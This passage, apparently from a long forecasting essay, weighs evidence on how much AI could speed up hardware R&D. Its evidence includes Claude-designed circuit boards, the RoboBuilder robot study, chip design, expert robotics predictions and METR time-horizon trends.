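Diario TI reports that Claude used instructions like these to write the specifications, draw the circuit diagrams, place the components and route the copper tracks between them. It also designed a 3D-printable case, wrote the firmware (the software that runs on the device) and listed the parts to buy. Staff at Diode Computers typed short prompts such as "continue" and occasionally asked a question. The circuits needed no corrections. The speakerphone still worked after weeks of use, and the other two devices were also in good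 condition.

Claude was not connected to manufacturing machines or measuring instruments, so Diode's engineers did all the building and testing, according to menow.fr's *Claude a conçu trois appareils électroniques*.

The two companies had started with much smaller tasks. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* describes work with an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, on reference designs, which show the parts a chip needs around it to run. Anthropic says models at that time couldn't reliably lay out a circuit board.

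Layout is difficult because every part and track takes up space that others need. The small components that steady a chip's power supply have to sit close to the chip, and earlier models often put them too far away or turned connectors the wrong way. Fable 5.2 routed the most delicate connections first, such as those for high-speed signals and large currents. On the speakerphone, it also moved some signals to different pins on two chips so that the tracks under the touch controls could stay in one layer without crossing, which meant the firmware had to use the new pins.

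Earlier models rarely checked their own layouts, even when the placement plainly left no room for the remaining connections. This helps explain why Diode spent a year on boards that were 95% complete but unusable. If a model routes 190 of a board's 200 connections, the last ten may be the hardest because other tracks already occupy the space, and an engineer might have to remove half the layout to fit them in. A 95% complete board could therefore save no time, while a complete one saves days. Fable 5.2 sometimes restarted a layout when the connections went wrong, according to Xataka's *Claude va un paso más allá del vibe coding*.

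This kind of threshold makes progress hard to forecast from time savings alone. An engineer who timed the work with each new model might have found no benefit for a year, then a large one with a single release. A test that gives partial credit would show some of the progress in between. Diode's PCB Gym is one such test, in which a model places the components and routes the connections on boards whose layout has been removed. Fable 5.2 scored 69%, compared with 25% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was released between them, so the gain may have been spread over two releases.

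Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on BenchCAD 2.1, almost twice Fable 5.1's score. The benchmark tests whether a model can reconstruct 3D parts, assemblies and circuit boards from drawings and images. Anthropic describes it as public, but Diario TI notes that nobody has independently validated either set of scores. Diode, which made the prototypes and wrote PCB Gym, also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, so both companies benefit from a good result.

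The three devices are working prototypes. They still lack electrical validation, certification, thermal tests and antenna tuning, as menow.fr notes. Without antenna tuning, a Bluetooth speakerphone can work well on a desk but lose its connection in the next room. Heat would be a bigger concern for a robot, because its motor-driver boards carry far more current than a speakerphone does.

### Boards from outside the two companies

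TecnoAndroid's *Claude Fable 5 progetta una PCB* describes how a hobbyist on Reddit produced a working board with the older Fable 5, the model that scored 25% on PCB Gym. The hobbyist's rules were that he or she would not personally edit or check the board, and that the model had to solve every problem that came up before production. Attempts with Opus 4.5 and some later models had failed.

Fable 5, a Claude model, designed a circuit board that holds a Raspberry Pi Pico (a small ready-made computer), four buttons and an electronic-paper display. It repeatedly chose the wrong components and had to revise the design. Another Claude model wrote the software, and the finished device works. Five assembled boards cost €130, and using Fable 5 cost about €390. TecnoAndroid thinks only someone who already understood electronics could have directed the work.

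This case gives useful independent support because it doesn't depend on Diode's engineers or tests. It also shows that a PCB Gym score is a poor predictor of how a model will do on a particular board. A model with a low score can complete an easy board, and a score of 69% doesn't mean that 69% of a company's designs would work.

Using a ready-made computer made the hobbyist's board easier to design, because human engineers had already designed the most demanding circuitry. The music synthesiser in Svensson (2026), *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, had the same advantage because it used a Daisy Seed3, a ready-made board for audio processing. Svensson asked for a module with a display, a filter and parts that a manufacturer could obtain. After some back and forth, Claude completed the design files, but the synthesiser had not yet been built.

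OpenAI makes a narrower claim for GPT-6 Astra, saying it can turn a finished circuit diagram into a fully routed board in KiCad, a free design program. Someone else still has to design the circuit. Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, asks whether the model, like most automatic routing tools, can do this only under tightly controlled conditions.

### Robots that people built and filmed

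Three successful devices can't show how often a model's designs fail, but *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that covers failures as well as successes. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked four coding agents to design robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a narrow bridge and a hanging rope. The agents used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

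Each agent could choose from about 3,000 snap-together parts of 132 types, including motors, gears and wheels. It also wrote a program of timed motor commands. The robots had no sensors to guide them, so they couldn't correct mistakes on the course. An agent had 30 simulations to find a design that crossed the course. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add one type of 3D-printed part that it designed itself. People then built every successful design by hand and ran it on a physical copy of the course.

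The first simulator relied on published data and estimates for the parts. None of the first 15 robots that passed in it crossed a real course, in 44 attempts. Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator by asking for measurements and studying videos of real runs. One measurement showed that a pin connecting two parts slipped at less than a fifth of the force the simulator had assumed. Once the simulator included such effects, 66% of the new designs that passed in it also crossed the real course.

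There were ten obstacles at three levels of difficulty, which gives 40 tasks per level across the four agents:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Passed in simulation | 39 | 28 | 19 |
| Crossed the real course | 30 | 19 | 8 |
| Crossed after one redesign | 37 | 25 | not tried |

On the hard courses, an agent produced a working robot in only a fifth of the tasks. A robot counted as successful if it crossed the course in any of up to three attempts. On the easy and medium courses, about 68% of individual attempts succeeded, which would be too low a rate for a product.

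The redesigns provide the best evidence so far that agents can learn from hardware failures. Each agent received videos of its failed robot and had to work out what went wrong. It could correct its copy of the simulator if the corrected version reproduced the failure, and then it designed a new robot. For example, Opus 5.5 saw its robot's spoked wheels spinning against a ridge, so it lowered the simulated friction there from 0.39 to 0.30. It replaced the wheels with rotating legs driven by a worm gear, and the new robot crossed. Across the easy and medium courses, one round of redesign cut real failures from 18 to 5. The success rate of designs that had passed in simulation rose from 73% to 93%.

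Some of that gain might have come without the videos, because a redesign also gave the agent new simulations and another attempt on the same course. Nehme and colleagues did not isolate the effect of correcting the simulator, and they describe the gain as recovery from a known failure. The gain doesn't show that an agent's next robot, for a different course, would be more likely to work.

Agents also struggled to satisfy many requirements at once. Each agent could cross at least nine of the ten easy obstacles when it designed a separate robot for each, but no single robot crossed more than six. The bridge requires a narrow robot, the bumps require high ground clearance, and the rope requires a light robot that can hang. Most commercial products must also meet conflicting requirements, so the single-robot result may be a better guide to how well agents would design products than the results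 for separate obstacles.

The agents' designs were well beyond what simpler search methods could find. A random search and an evolutionary algorithm passed none of the tasks, even with the same number of simulations as the agents and all the parts available. But no human engineers designed for the same courses, so the study can't be used to estimate a task speed-up.

Much physical work remained after the agents designed the robots. The team spent an estimated 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 of them, and a faster model would not have shortened the assembly. The median successful design had 114 pieces and took about 80 minutes to assemble. The successful design with the fewest pieces for the same task typically had fewer than half as many. Nobody had asked the agents to make their robots easy to build, and if they had used that few pieces, assembly would have taken about half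 an hour per robot.

A redesign took about two hours of human work on average, and some also needed several hours of printing. Redesigns were this quick because the parts snap together and can be reused. A robot with machined joints and custom circuit boards could need weeks for each redesign, though the same kind of video feedback might still reduce the number of redesigns. The RoboBuilder robots were working prototypes, and the study did not test their durability or safety.

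### Computer chips

In chip design, finished design files are even further from a working product. Engineers write a description of what the chip should do, test it in simulation, convert it into logic gates, and then place and connect those gates in a layout. A factory then takes months to make the chip. Engineers can sometimes repair a faulty circuit board with a soldering iron and a piece of wire, but a serious fault in a chip usually means making a new version.

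The longest-running dispute about AI in this field concerns AlphaChip, a Google system that uses reinforcement learning to place a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google's researchers claimed that in under six hours it could produce a placement at least as good as a human expert's. A group at the University of California, San Diego, later rebuilt the method and found that older algorithms and commercial software often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had used far less computing power and had not first trained the system on other chips. Outsiders can't easily settle the argument because Google's chip designs are secret.

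Google has used AlphaChip placements in processors that run in its data centres, so this AI contribution reached volume manufacture. Experts still disagree about whether AlphaChip improved on the alternatives. A product's success shows that the AI's part of the design was good enough, but a conventional tool might have produced an equally good chip in the same time.

Language models could take on more of the chip design process than block placement. According to Xataka, a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis puts Fable 5.2 well ahead of other models in chip design, but the comparison doesn't measure how long a real chip would take. If an agent turns a written specification into a complete processor layout, the result is still only a set of files that pass checks until a factory makes the chip. The rules the layout follows also matter, because some research projects use rules for an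 imaginary manufacturing process that no factory offers.

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents AI-driven chip design mainly as a goal for the next ten years. The group includes researchers from universities, chip makers and AI companies, among them Azalia Mirhoseini, who co-led AlphaChip. They write that AI methods change over months and hardware over years, and want AI to help close that gap by automating tasks such as writing and checking the chip's description. They also call for open data and standard tests, which would make disputes like the one over AlphaChip easier to resolve.

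### What one successful design can show

A single working device disproves the claim that AI can't design one. A forecaster who had considered a complete board impossible before 2030 would have to revise that view. A success rate is much harder to infer. A model whose boards worked half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of producing three working boards in a row. A company that tried ten boards and announced the best three would be more likely to report three successes.

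To estimate a success rate, a forecaster needs a list of attempts drawn up before the results were known. RoboBuilder comes close to providing one, since it set its 120 tasks in advance and reports the failures. But each agent tried each task only once, and all the courses tested small robots built from one set of parts.

Claude prepared each of the three boards for manufacture in under a day, but the effect on a project depends on how long an engineer would have taken and how long the later steps take. If an engineer needs ten working days to design a board, the manufacturer needs ten to make and assemble it, and testing and certification take 40, the project takes 60 days. If AI designs the board in one day, the project takes 51 days, which is about 1.18 times as fast.

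Getting the board right first time could matter more than designing it quickly. If the engineer's first version had a fault that took two days to correct and ten more to remanufacture, the human project would take 72 days, and a correct AI design would make the project 1.41 times as fast. If only the AI's board had the fault, even a one-day correction would bring the AI project to 62 days, slightly longer than the 60 days without AI. The three devices needed no circuit fixes, and if that holds over many more boards, it may be more valuable than designing each one in a day.

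Companies could use their own records to measure how AI affects whole projects. Diode Computers claims in an advertisement that AI lets it finish a months-long design project in days, but the claim covers only design, and an advertisement can't substitute for project records. Diode would be in a good position to provide such records. Ur Rehman, writing for the company, says its customers want production-grade hardware on start-up schedules and connect its boards to test stands, planes and robots.

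A useful record would give the dates when each project started, produced a working prototype and passed its final tests. It would include abandoned projects and cover similar boards from before and after the company adopted AI. No published account of these cases contains such a record, so none measures how much AI sped up hardware projects. A company that has kept its old order forms and test reports could compile the record from them without running a new experiment.

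## Expert forecasts and the record of robot predictions

Without such records, many forecasts about robots and hardware are expert judgements, and experts have been predicting household robots for more than forty years. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who ran the simulated toddler and office tests, also collected published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. Their plot, titled "Robotics is always about a decade away", shows each predicted date against the year the prediction was made.

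In 1983, a Wall Street analyst told *TIME* magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years off. In 2005, South Korea's information minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues judge such forecasts to have been overoptimistic so far. This is a general assessment rather than a measured share of predictions that came true, and some of the predictions on their chart are not yet due. Newspapers are also more likely to print a prediction of a robot in every home than a forecast of slow progress, so published predictions are probably more optimistic than roboticists as a group have been.

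The old predictions are hard to score because their wording is vague. Robot vacuum cleaners sell in the millions, but whether the analyst's personal robot market arrived late or not at all depends on whether a machine that does one chore counts as a personal robot.

### Brooks's scorecard

In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year for 32 years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026). He has scored them since. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and is now chief technology officer of Robust AI, which makes robots for warehouses and factories. He predicted that most of the events on his list would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and that others would happen "by" a given year or not in his lifetime, which he takes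 to mean not before 2050.

In mid-2026, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, went through the list again. These are his main predictions about robots:

| Event | Prediction made in 2018 | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Still open |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable product not before 2035 | No lab demonstration yet |
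| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct, with no solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration not before 2025, deployment not before 2028 | Correct, with no plausible demonstration |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Still open |

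Brooks declared the two 2028 predictions correct about 18 months early because he had seen no real progress towards either robot. In January, he had said that his whole list "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic".

His record is less impressive than it sounds, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date given, and robots have usually come late. Anyone who had written "not before 2028" beside every robot in the table would also have made no mistakes so far. Brooks acknowledges this problem in his space travel predictions. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet expects to mark them "not wrong" when the years arrive. Of the robot predictions in the table, only the one about hands has a latest date, and he added "I hope!" to it. The scorecard is therefore good evidence against people who expected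 these robots by now, but it is of little use for predicting when they will come.

The prediction about hands is also the most likely to fail. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in November 2026, describes a Chinese company selling advanced hands for $50,000 each. The best hands now match or surpass human dexterity, according to the Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Brooks may already have been too pessimistic if "generally available" means on sale to anyone with the money, but his dates look more likely to hold if it means a hand that a robot can use as skilfully as a person does.

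How well robots work in homes is also disputed. Brooks says the "homes" in company videos are film sets with wide walkways and nobody else around. But Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, reports that its robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes it had not seen before. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the company ran this test itself and counted any attempt needing a safety intervention as a failure. If tasks succeed independently, a robot with that success rate would finish two in a row only 31% of the time, which is well short of a reliable product.

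Predictions are harder to score when companies deliver something different from what people had expected. Brooks's predictions about driverless taxis referred to cars that needed no human help. Waymo's taxis have no driver on board, but remote staff can give them instructions, and Brooks has loosened his definition to include them. Home robots raise the same problem. 1X sells its humanoid NEO with remote supervision by an expert for chores it can't yet do alone, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an assessment that it needs an operator for most tasks. Epoch AI avoids this ambiguity in its review of robot abilities by counting only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. The distinction also matters in a laboratory, because a remotely operated arm still takes up an operator's time.

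### Whether past errors should lower new forecasts

Many failed predictions that robots are imminent make the next such prediction less informative, but they don't show that the robots are far away. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a general household robot within ten years at 20%. Suppose also that experts would announce it as imminent 90% of the time if it were that close, and 80% of the time if it weren't. A new announcement should then raise the forecaster's estimate only to 22%, and the earlier failures are no reason to lower it below 20%.

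The best argument for a lower starting figure is how long technologies have actually taken, regardless of what people predicted. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale. He thinks people make bad forecasts because they see progress on one of these time scales and expect it on another.

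Brooks's main example is the self-driving car. He first heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987. The wider public began to see the idea as practical only after a US government competition in 2007, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo now has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a small fraction of the cars there. This history partly answers the objection that today's methods are new. According to Brooks, deep neural networks took over image recognition in 2012, and driverless taxis still took more than a decade to become common in a few cities.

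ChinaTalk's reporters left the conference with a similar view. Benchmarks, hardware and training methods had all improved in a year, but a non-expert would hardly have noticed. A roboticist had told them in 2025 that solving the "generalized robot brain" would get the field only about 20% of the way to any real impact.

The best counterargument is that the old forecasts were about a different kind of machine. Engineers used to program robots by hand for each situation, which works in a factory but not in a cluttered kitchen. A general-purpose model can work out the steps toward a spoken goal and use what it has learned from text and images about objects that no engineer prepared it for. Bhamidipaty and colleagues take this argument seriously despite the record they collected, and think the predicted robots are now coming.

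GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.48% on RoboDojo, the benchmark of simulated arm tasks, which was enough to beat every specialised policy on the leaderboard. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, reached 64.9% at its highest effort setting. Part of the jump may come from the testing, since different set-ups have given very different scores on this benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) measured models directly controlling robot arms. Its trend, fitted to the record scores of models released between July and October 2026, shows scores doubling every 53.9 days. Over the same period, the best completion rate for parts of tasks rose 4.4-fold and the lowest cost per completed part fell 6.2-fold.

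Four months is a very short record, and a completion rate can't keep doubling. At that pace, a model at 20% would reach 100% in about 125 days, so growth has to slow within months. The models were also still too imprecise and slow to finish the tasks in a realistic time.

Robots have become much cheaper as well. According to the Hindustan Times, one humanoid from the mid-2000s cost around $1 million new, and an equivalent costs about $50,000 today. The average price of humanoids from Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025.

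Fast-rising benchmark scores and Brooks's long time scales for deployment conflict less than they seem to. Brooks describes a "gold rush" after an idea works in the laboratory, when major improvements arrive every six months or so. The scores fit that description, and deployment could still be slow. His time scales are therefore a reason to lower forecasts of robots in homes a good deal, but forecasts of what robots can do in a laboratory much less.

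R&D falls somewhere between the two. A laboratory needs only one robot that works in one room with engineers nearby, so it can start using the robot years before a mass market exists. Researchers at universities and AI companies are already the main customers of the Chinese hardware makers ChinaTalk met. But problems unrelated to AI can also delay the use of robots in research. In July 2026, the US communications regulator put new four-legged and humanoid robots, and their parts, on an import blacklist. A Unitree salesperson said the company had licences for all its current models, but that the rule restricts sales of future ones.

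### What roboticists and companies now expect

Recent forecasts disagree by a decade or more, partly because some are about what robots can do and others are about how widely people use them. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said general-purpose humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", not five years away. That September, Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* presents the two as opposing views. Taken literally, Huang's forecast falls before March 2030 and Brooks's after September 2035.

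Both predictions could still be right. Huang seems to be predicting when humanoids will be capable, while Brooks is predicting when they will be deployed profitably. A humanoid might do most household chores in 2029 and lose money for its maker until 2036. Both men also have business interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips for robots, and Robust AI's wheeled machines compete with humanoids for warehouse work.

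In January 2026, Aleš Ude of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia said that general-purpose robots for homes and hospitals could become a reality within a decade (Ta Nea, *Τα οικιακά ρομπότ παίρνουν το σίδερο και βάζουν πλυντήριο*, 2026). This is mostly a capability forecast, with the same ten-year span as the analyst's in 1983. Ude is more careful than the analyst, though, because he says it remains uncertain what the robots will be able to do by then. He says they still lack common sense, meaning the ability to respond sensibly to unexpected events.

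The software company SoftServe asked its own robotics engineers when robots would become a normal part of household life. Of those who answered, 44% expected this in 5 to 10 years and 41% in more than ten, according to 24 Техно's *Опрос SoftServe показал, когда роботы станут частью повседневной жизни*. This is weak evidence because it comes from an internal survey by a company that sells robotics services. The engineers also put robots that could fully replace skilled workers such as electricians among the three hardest goals, which is relevant to R&D because building a prototype takes that kind of skill.

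In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus forecast that domestic humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. This deployment forecast has held up fairly well. Companies were offering such robots for sale by November, but had not disclosed how many they had shipped.

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, makes the boldest recent forecast. He told the Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot would be able to assemble other robots like itself. He reasons that by the time a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, it will already have access to AI that can plan the whole job. Robots now lack that reliability. The forecast also covers only assembly. Factories would still have to make the motors and gearboxes, so this would be one step towards the industrial explosion that Forethought describes.

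### The gap between two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of dated events. In late July 2026, it forecast the first "weakly general" AI for August 2028 and the first "general AI system" for October 2032. Both are capability forecasts. Only the second requires a robot, so the gap of about four years could be read as an estimate of how far physical skill will lag behind other abilities.

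To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game. For the later question, the system must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must also do very well on tests of expert knowledge and programming, and pass a two-hour conversation test, with images and sound, in which judges try to catch it out.

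Each question resolves only when a single system meets all its requirements. If AI could build the model car in 2030 but couldn't fool the judges until 2032, robotics would contribute nothing to the gap between the two questions' dates. The gap could also understate any physical lag, because AI companies have little reason to test new models on an old Atari game, which may delay the earlier date. A lack of testing could delay the later date too, since a capable robot wouldn't settle the question until somebody bought the model car kit and ran the test. The two questions also attract partly different forecasters.

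Even a perfect measure of this lag would cover only assembly from a kit, where somebody else has already designed the car, made the parts and checked that they fit. Those steps make up most of physical R&D. Both forecasts also predate Astra's release and Fable 5.2's result on RoboDojo. These developments are relevant mainly to the second question, though Astra's weakness at precise movements would matter for assembling a model car with many small parts.

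### Forecasts that leave out robots, or put them last

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could qualify without doing any manual work. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100.

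This forecast is about cognitive capability, so in the substitution formula it concerns C, the supply of thinking, but not E, the number of experiments. It also gives another reason not to read much into the four-year gap on Metaculus. The institute's definition excludes physical work, yet its date is about fifteen years later than the one for Metaculus's general system, which includes a robot. Differences in who is forecasting and how demanding their definitions are can easily affect the date more than the robot requirement does.

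The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the course of AI, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI first automates AI research, and the resulting superintelligent systems then direct a rapid industrial build-up that includes manufacturing robots. A delay in automating AI research would therefore delay the robots too. The scenario covers both deployment and faster R&D, but it describes one possible sequence of events and doesn't give a probability for each step. A forecaster who expects specialised policies and cheaper hardware to improve robots without superintelligence could reasonably put useful laboratory robots earlier in the sequence and mass production much later.

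## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Expert forecasts disagree by a decade or more, so a forecaster may prefer to start from the experiments. Most of the experiments were short and small, which limits how far their results generalize.

### Three successes in three trials

When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 set up the robot dog alone, Claude connected to the camera in all three trials. Call its true success rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of three successes is p × p × p, or p³. At 95% confidence, the lowest rate compatible with the result is the one that would produce three successes only 5% of the time:

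p³ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

The true success rate could therefore be as low as 37%. (This is a one-sided limit. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which lowers the limit to 29%.)

Anthropic calls Claude "quite reliable" at the tasks it could do, and that may well be true. Claude completed five tasks three times each, and pooling those 15 successes would raise the lower limit on its success rate to 82%. But pooling treats the five tasks as equally difficult, and all of them involved the same kind of robot. To show a success rate of at least 90% on one task, Claude would need 29 successes in a row. To show at least 99%, which a laboratory might want before leaving a robot unattended overnight, it would need 299.

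Failures are just as uncertain. A model that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate of 63%.

The completion times are better evidence, because the gap between Claude and people is so large that it is unlikely to be due to luck. Claude took less than ten minutes to do work that had taken people hours, and its times varied little between trials, apart from one slow attempt at detecting the ball.

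### Two test dates

In August 2025, the team with Claude was twice as fast as the team without AI, and in June 2026 Claude alone was 37.7 times as fast as the team without AI. An exponential curve through those two points predicts that the same four tasks will take 30 seconds in April 2027. A straight line predicts about five minutes, and a curve that has already levelled off predicts nine and a half. All three fit the data perfectly, because two points can't determine a curve's shape. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since the first is for people with AI help.

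A change from failure to success is even less informative. Suppose a skilled engineer would need two hours to connect to the robot. Claude's failure in 2025 suggests that its time horizon for this kind of work was below two hours, and its success in 2026 suggests that it had risen above that. Those results fit a rise from 110 minutes to 130, with a doubling time of about three and a half years, but they also fit a rise from one minute to 20 hours, with a doubling time of about a month.

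Anthropic also chose tasks that volunteers could attempt in a day, which leaves out most of the delays in a hardware project. If a robot breaks down once every 20 working days on average and takes a week to repair, a one-day test has about a 95% chance of showing no breakdown. A 100-day project would have five breakdowns on average, and the repairs would take 25 working days. A one-day test is also too short to include waiting for a replacement part or redesigning one.

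AI can also lose its advantage as the work gets longer. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR has found that agents often beat people on small, cheap tasks but fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. METR first tried this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed, though METR considers this estimate very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure would suit hardware well because it includes the cost of experiments, such as printed parts and robot time for a gripper.

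### The time-horizon record

Finding a trend requires testing many models on one scale, and METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and uses the typical time of successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

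Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and got about the same result, 196 days. Recent growth has been faster. Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

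METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways they differ from real work, which METR itself acknowledges. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Hardware work differs on all these points. An engineer has to coordinate with suppliers and make the most of a few prototypes, and a single bad command can break a robot arm.

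Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. It adds harder tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Progress on some abilities is still exponential, but the models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Hardware development needs the same skill, because somebody has to decide what a gripper must do before it counts as finished. The agents in the SEAR study had a similar weakness, as they practised on starting positions that were too easy.

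### Other fields, including driving

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's driver-assistance software:

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
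| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

For driving, METR used reports of how far Teslas went before a human had to take over, and converted distance into time. If interventions happen at random and a car drives for an hour on average between them, it has a 50% chance of lasting 42 minutes (60 × ln 2) without one, so its horizon is 42 minutes. The data are weak, because people may use the software only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. But driving is the only field in the study where software controls a real machine, and it improved most slowly.

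The study's written results give no trend for robot arms. METR describes how it would estimate human times for RLBench, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks, and lists a more detailed analysis as future work. Time horizons may also be a poor measure for such tasks. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and METR found that this barely holds for questions about videos. For example, picking up a cup takes a person two seconds, but it isn't necessarily easier for a robot than algebra that takes a person an hour.

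The computer-use results may be a better parallel for robots. Most of the sampled failures on the benchmark involved clicking slightly in the wrong place, even when the model had planned the steps correctly. Astra had similar trouble with precision when it controlled robot arms. Computer use was about two years behind the software group but improving about as fast.

The growth rate matters more than the starting point in a long forecast. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold in five years, while one that doubles every 20 months, as in driving, grows eightfold. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it warns that benchmarks tend to cover work that AI is relatively good at, and that their creators may choose fields where they expect quick progress.

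### From half the time to nearly always

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Under METR's own model, raising the bar to 80% makes the time horizon about five times shorter. The model's typical slope is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. The odds of failure are even at the 50% horizon and one to four at the 80% horizon. Dividing the odds by four takes 2.3 halvings of the task's length, which is a factor of about five.

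Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same fivefold gap in their data, but the gap can be larger for a particular model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, almost an elevenfold gap.

By the same formula, a model's 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are alike.

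A model that succeeds on half its tasks is more useful if people can tell in advance which tasks it will complete. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineering team could learn which jobs to give the model, but retrying would not help with jobs it always fails.

Suppose someone wants to know when AI could do the whole design stage of a hardware project as a single task. If that stage takes 20 weeks, it is about 800 working hours. Starting from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's 2025 and early-2026 tasks could measure reliably, a model needs 5.6 doublings to reach it at 50%. Reaching it at 80% takes 2.3 more:

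| Doubling time | Years to 50% success | Years to 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 months, as in driving | 9.4 | 13.3 |

These dates assume that AI starts at the same level in hardware design as in software, which nobody has measured. The starting level can be much lower in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the times of people new to a project. Someone who knows the project works faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company.

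AI is still improving quickly on that real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Using METR's typical slope for how success falls with task length, that is equivalent to the length of task AI can complete doubling about every four months. But Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. Success also varied greatly by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A hardware forecaster should expect at least as much variation between tasks such as writing a driver and diagnosing a slipping gear.

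### Why the latest values are unreliable

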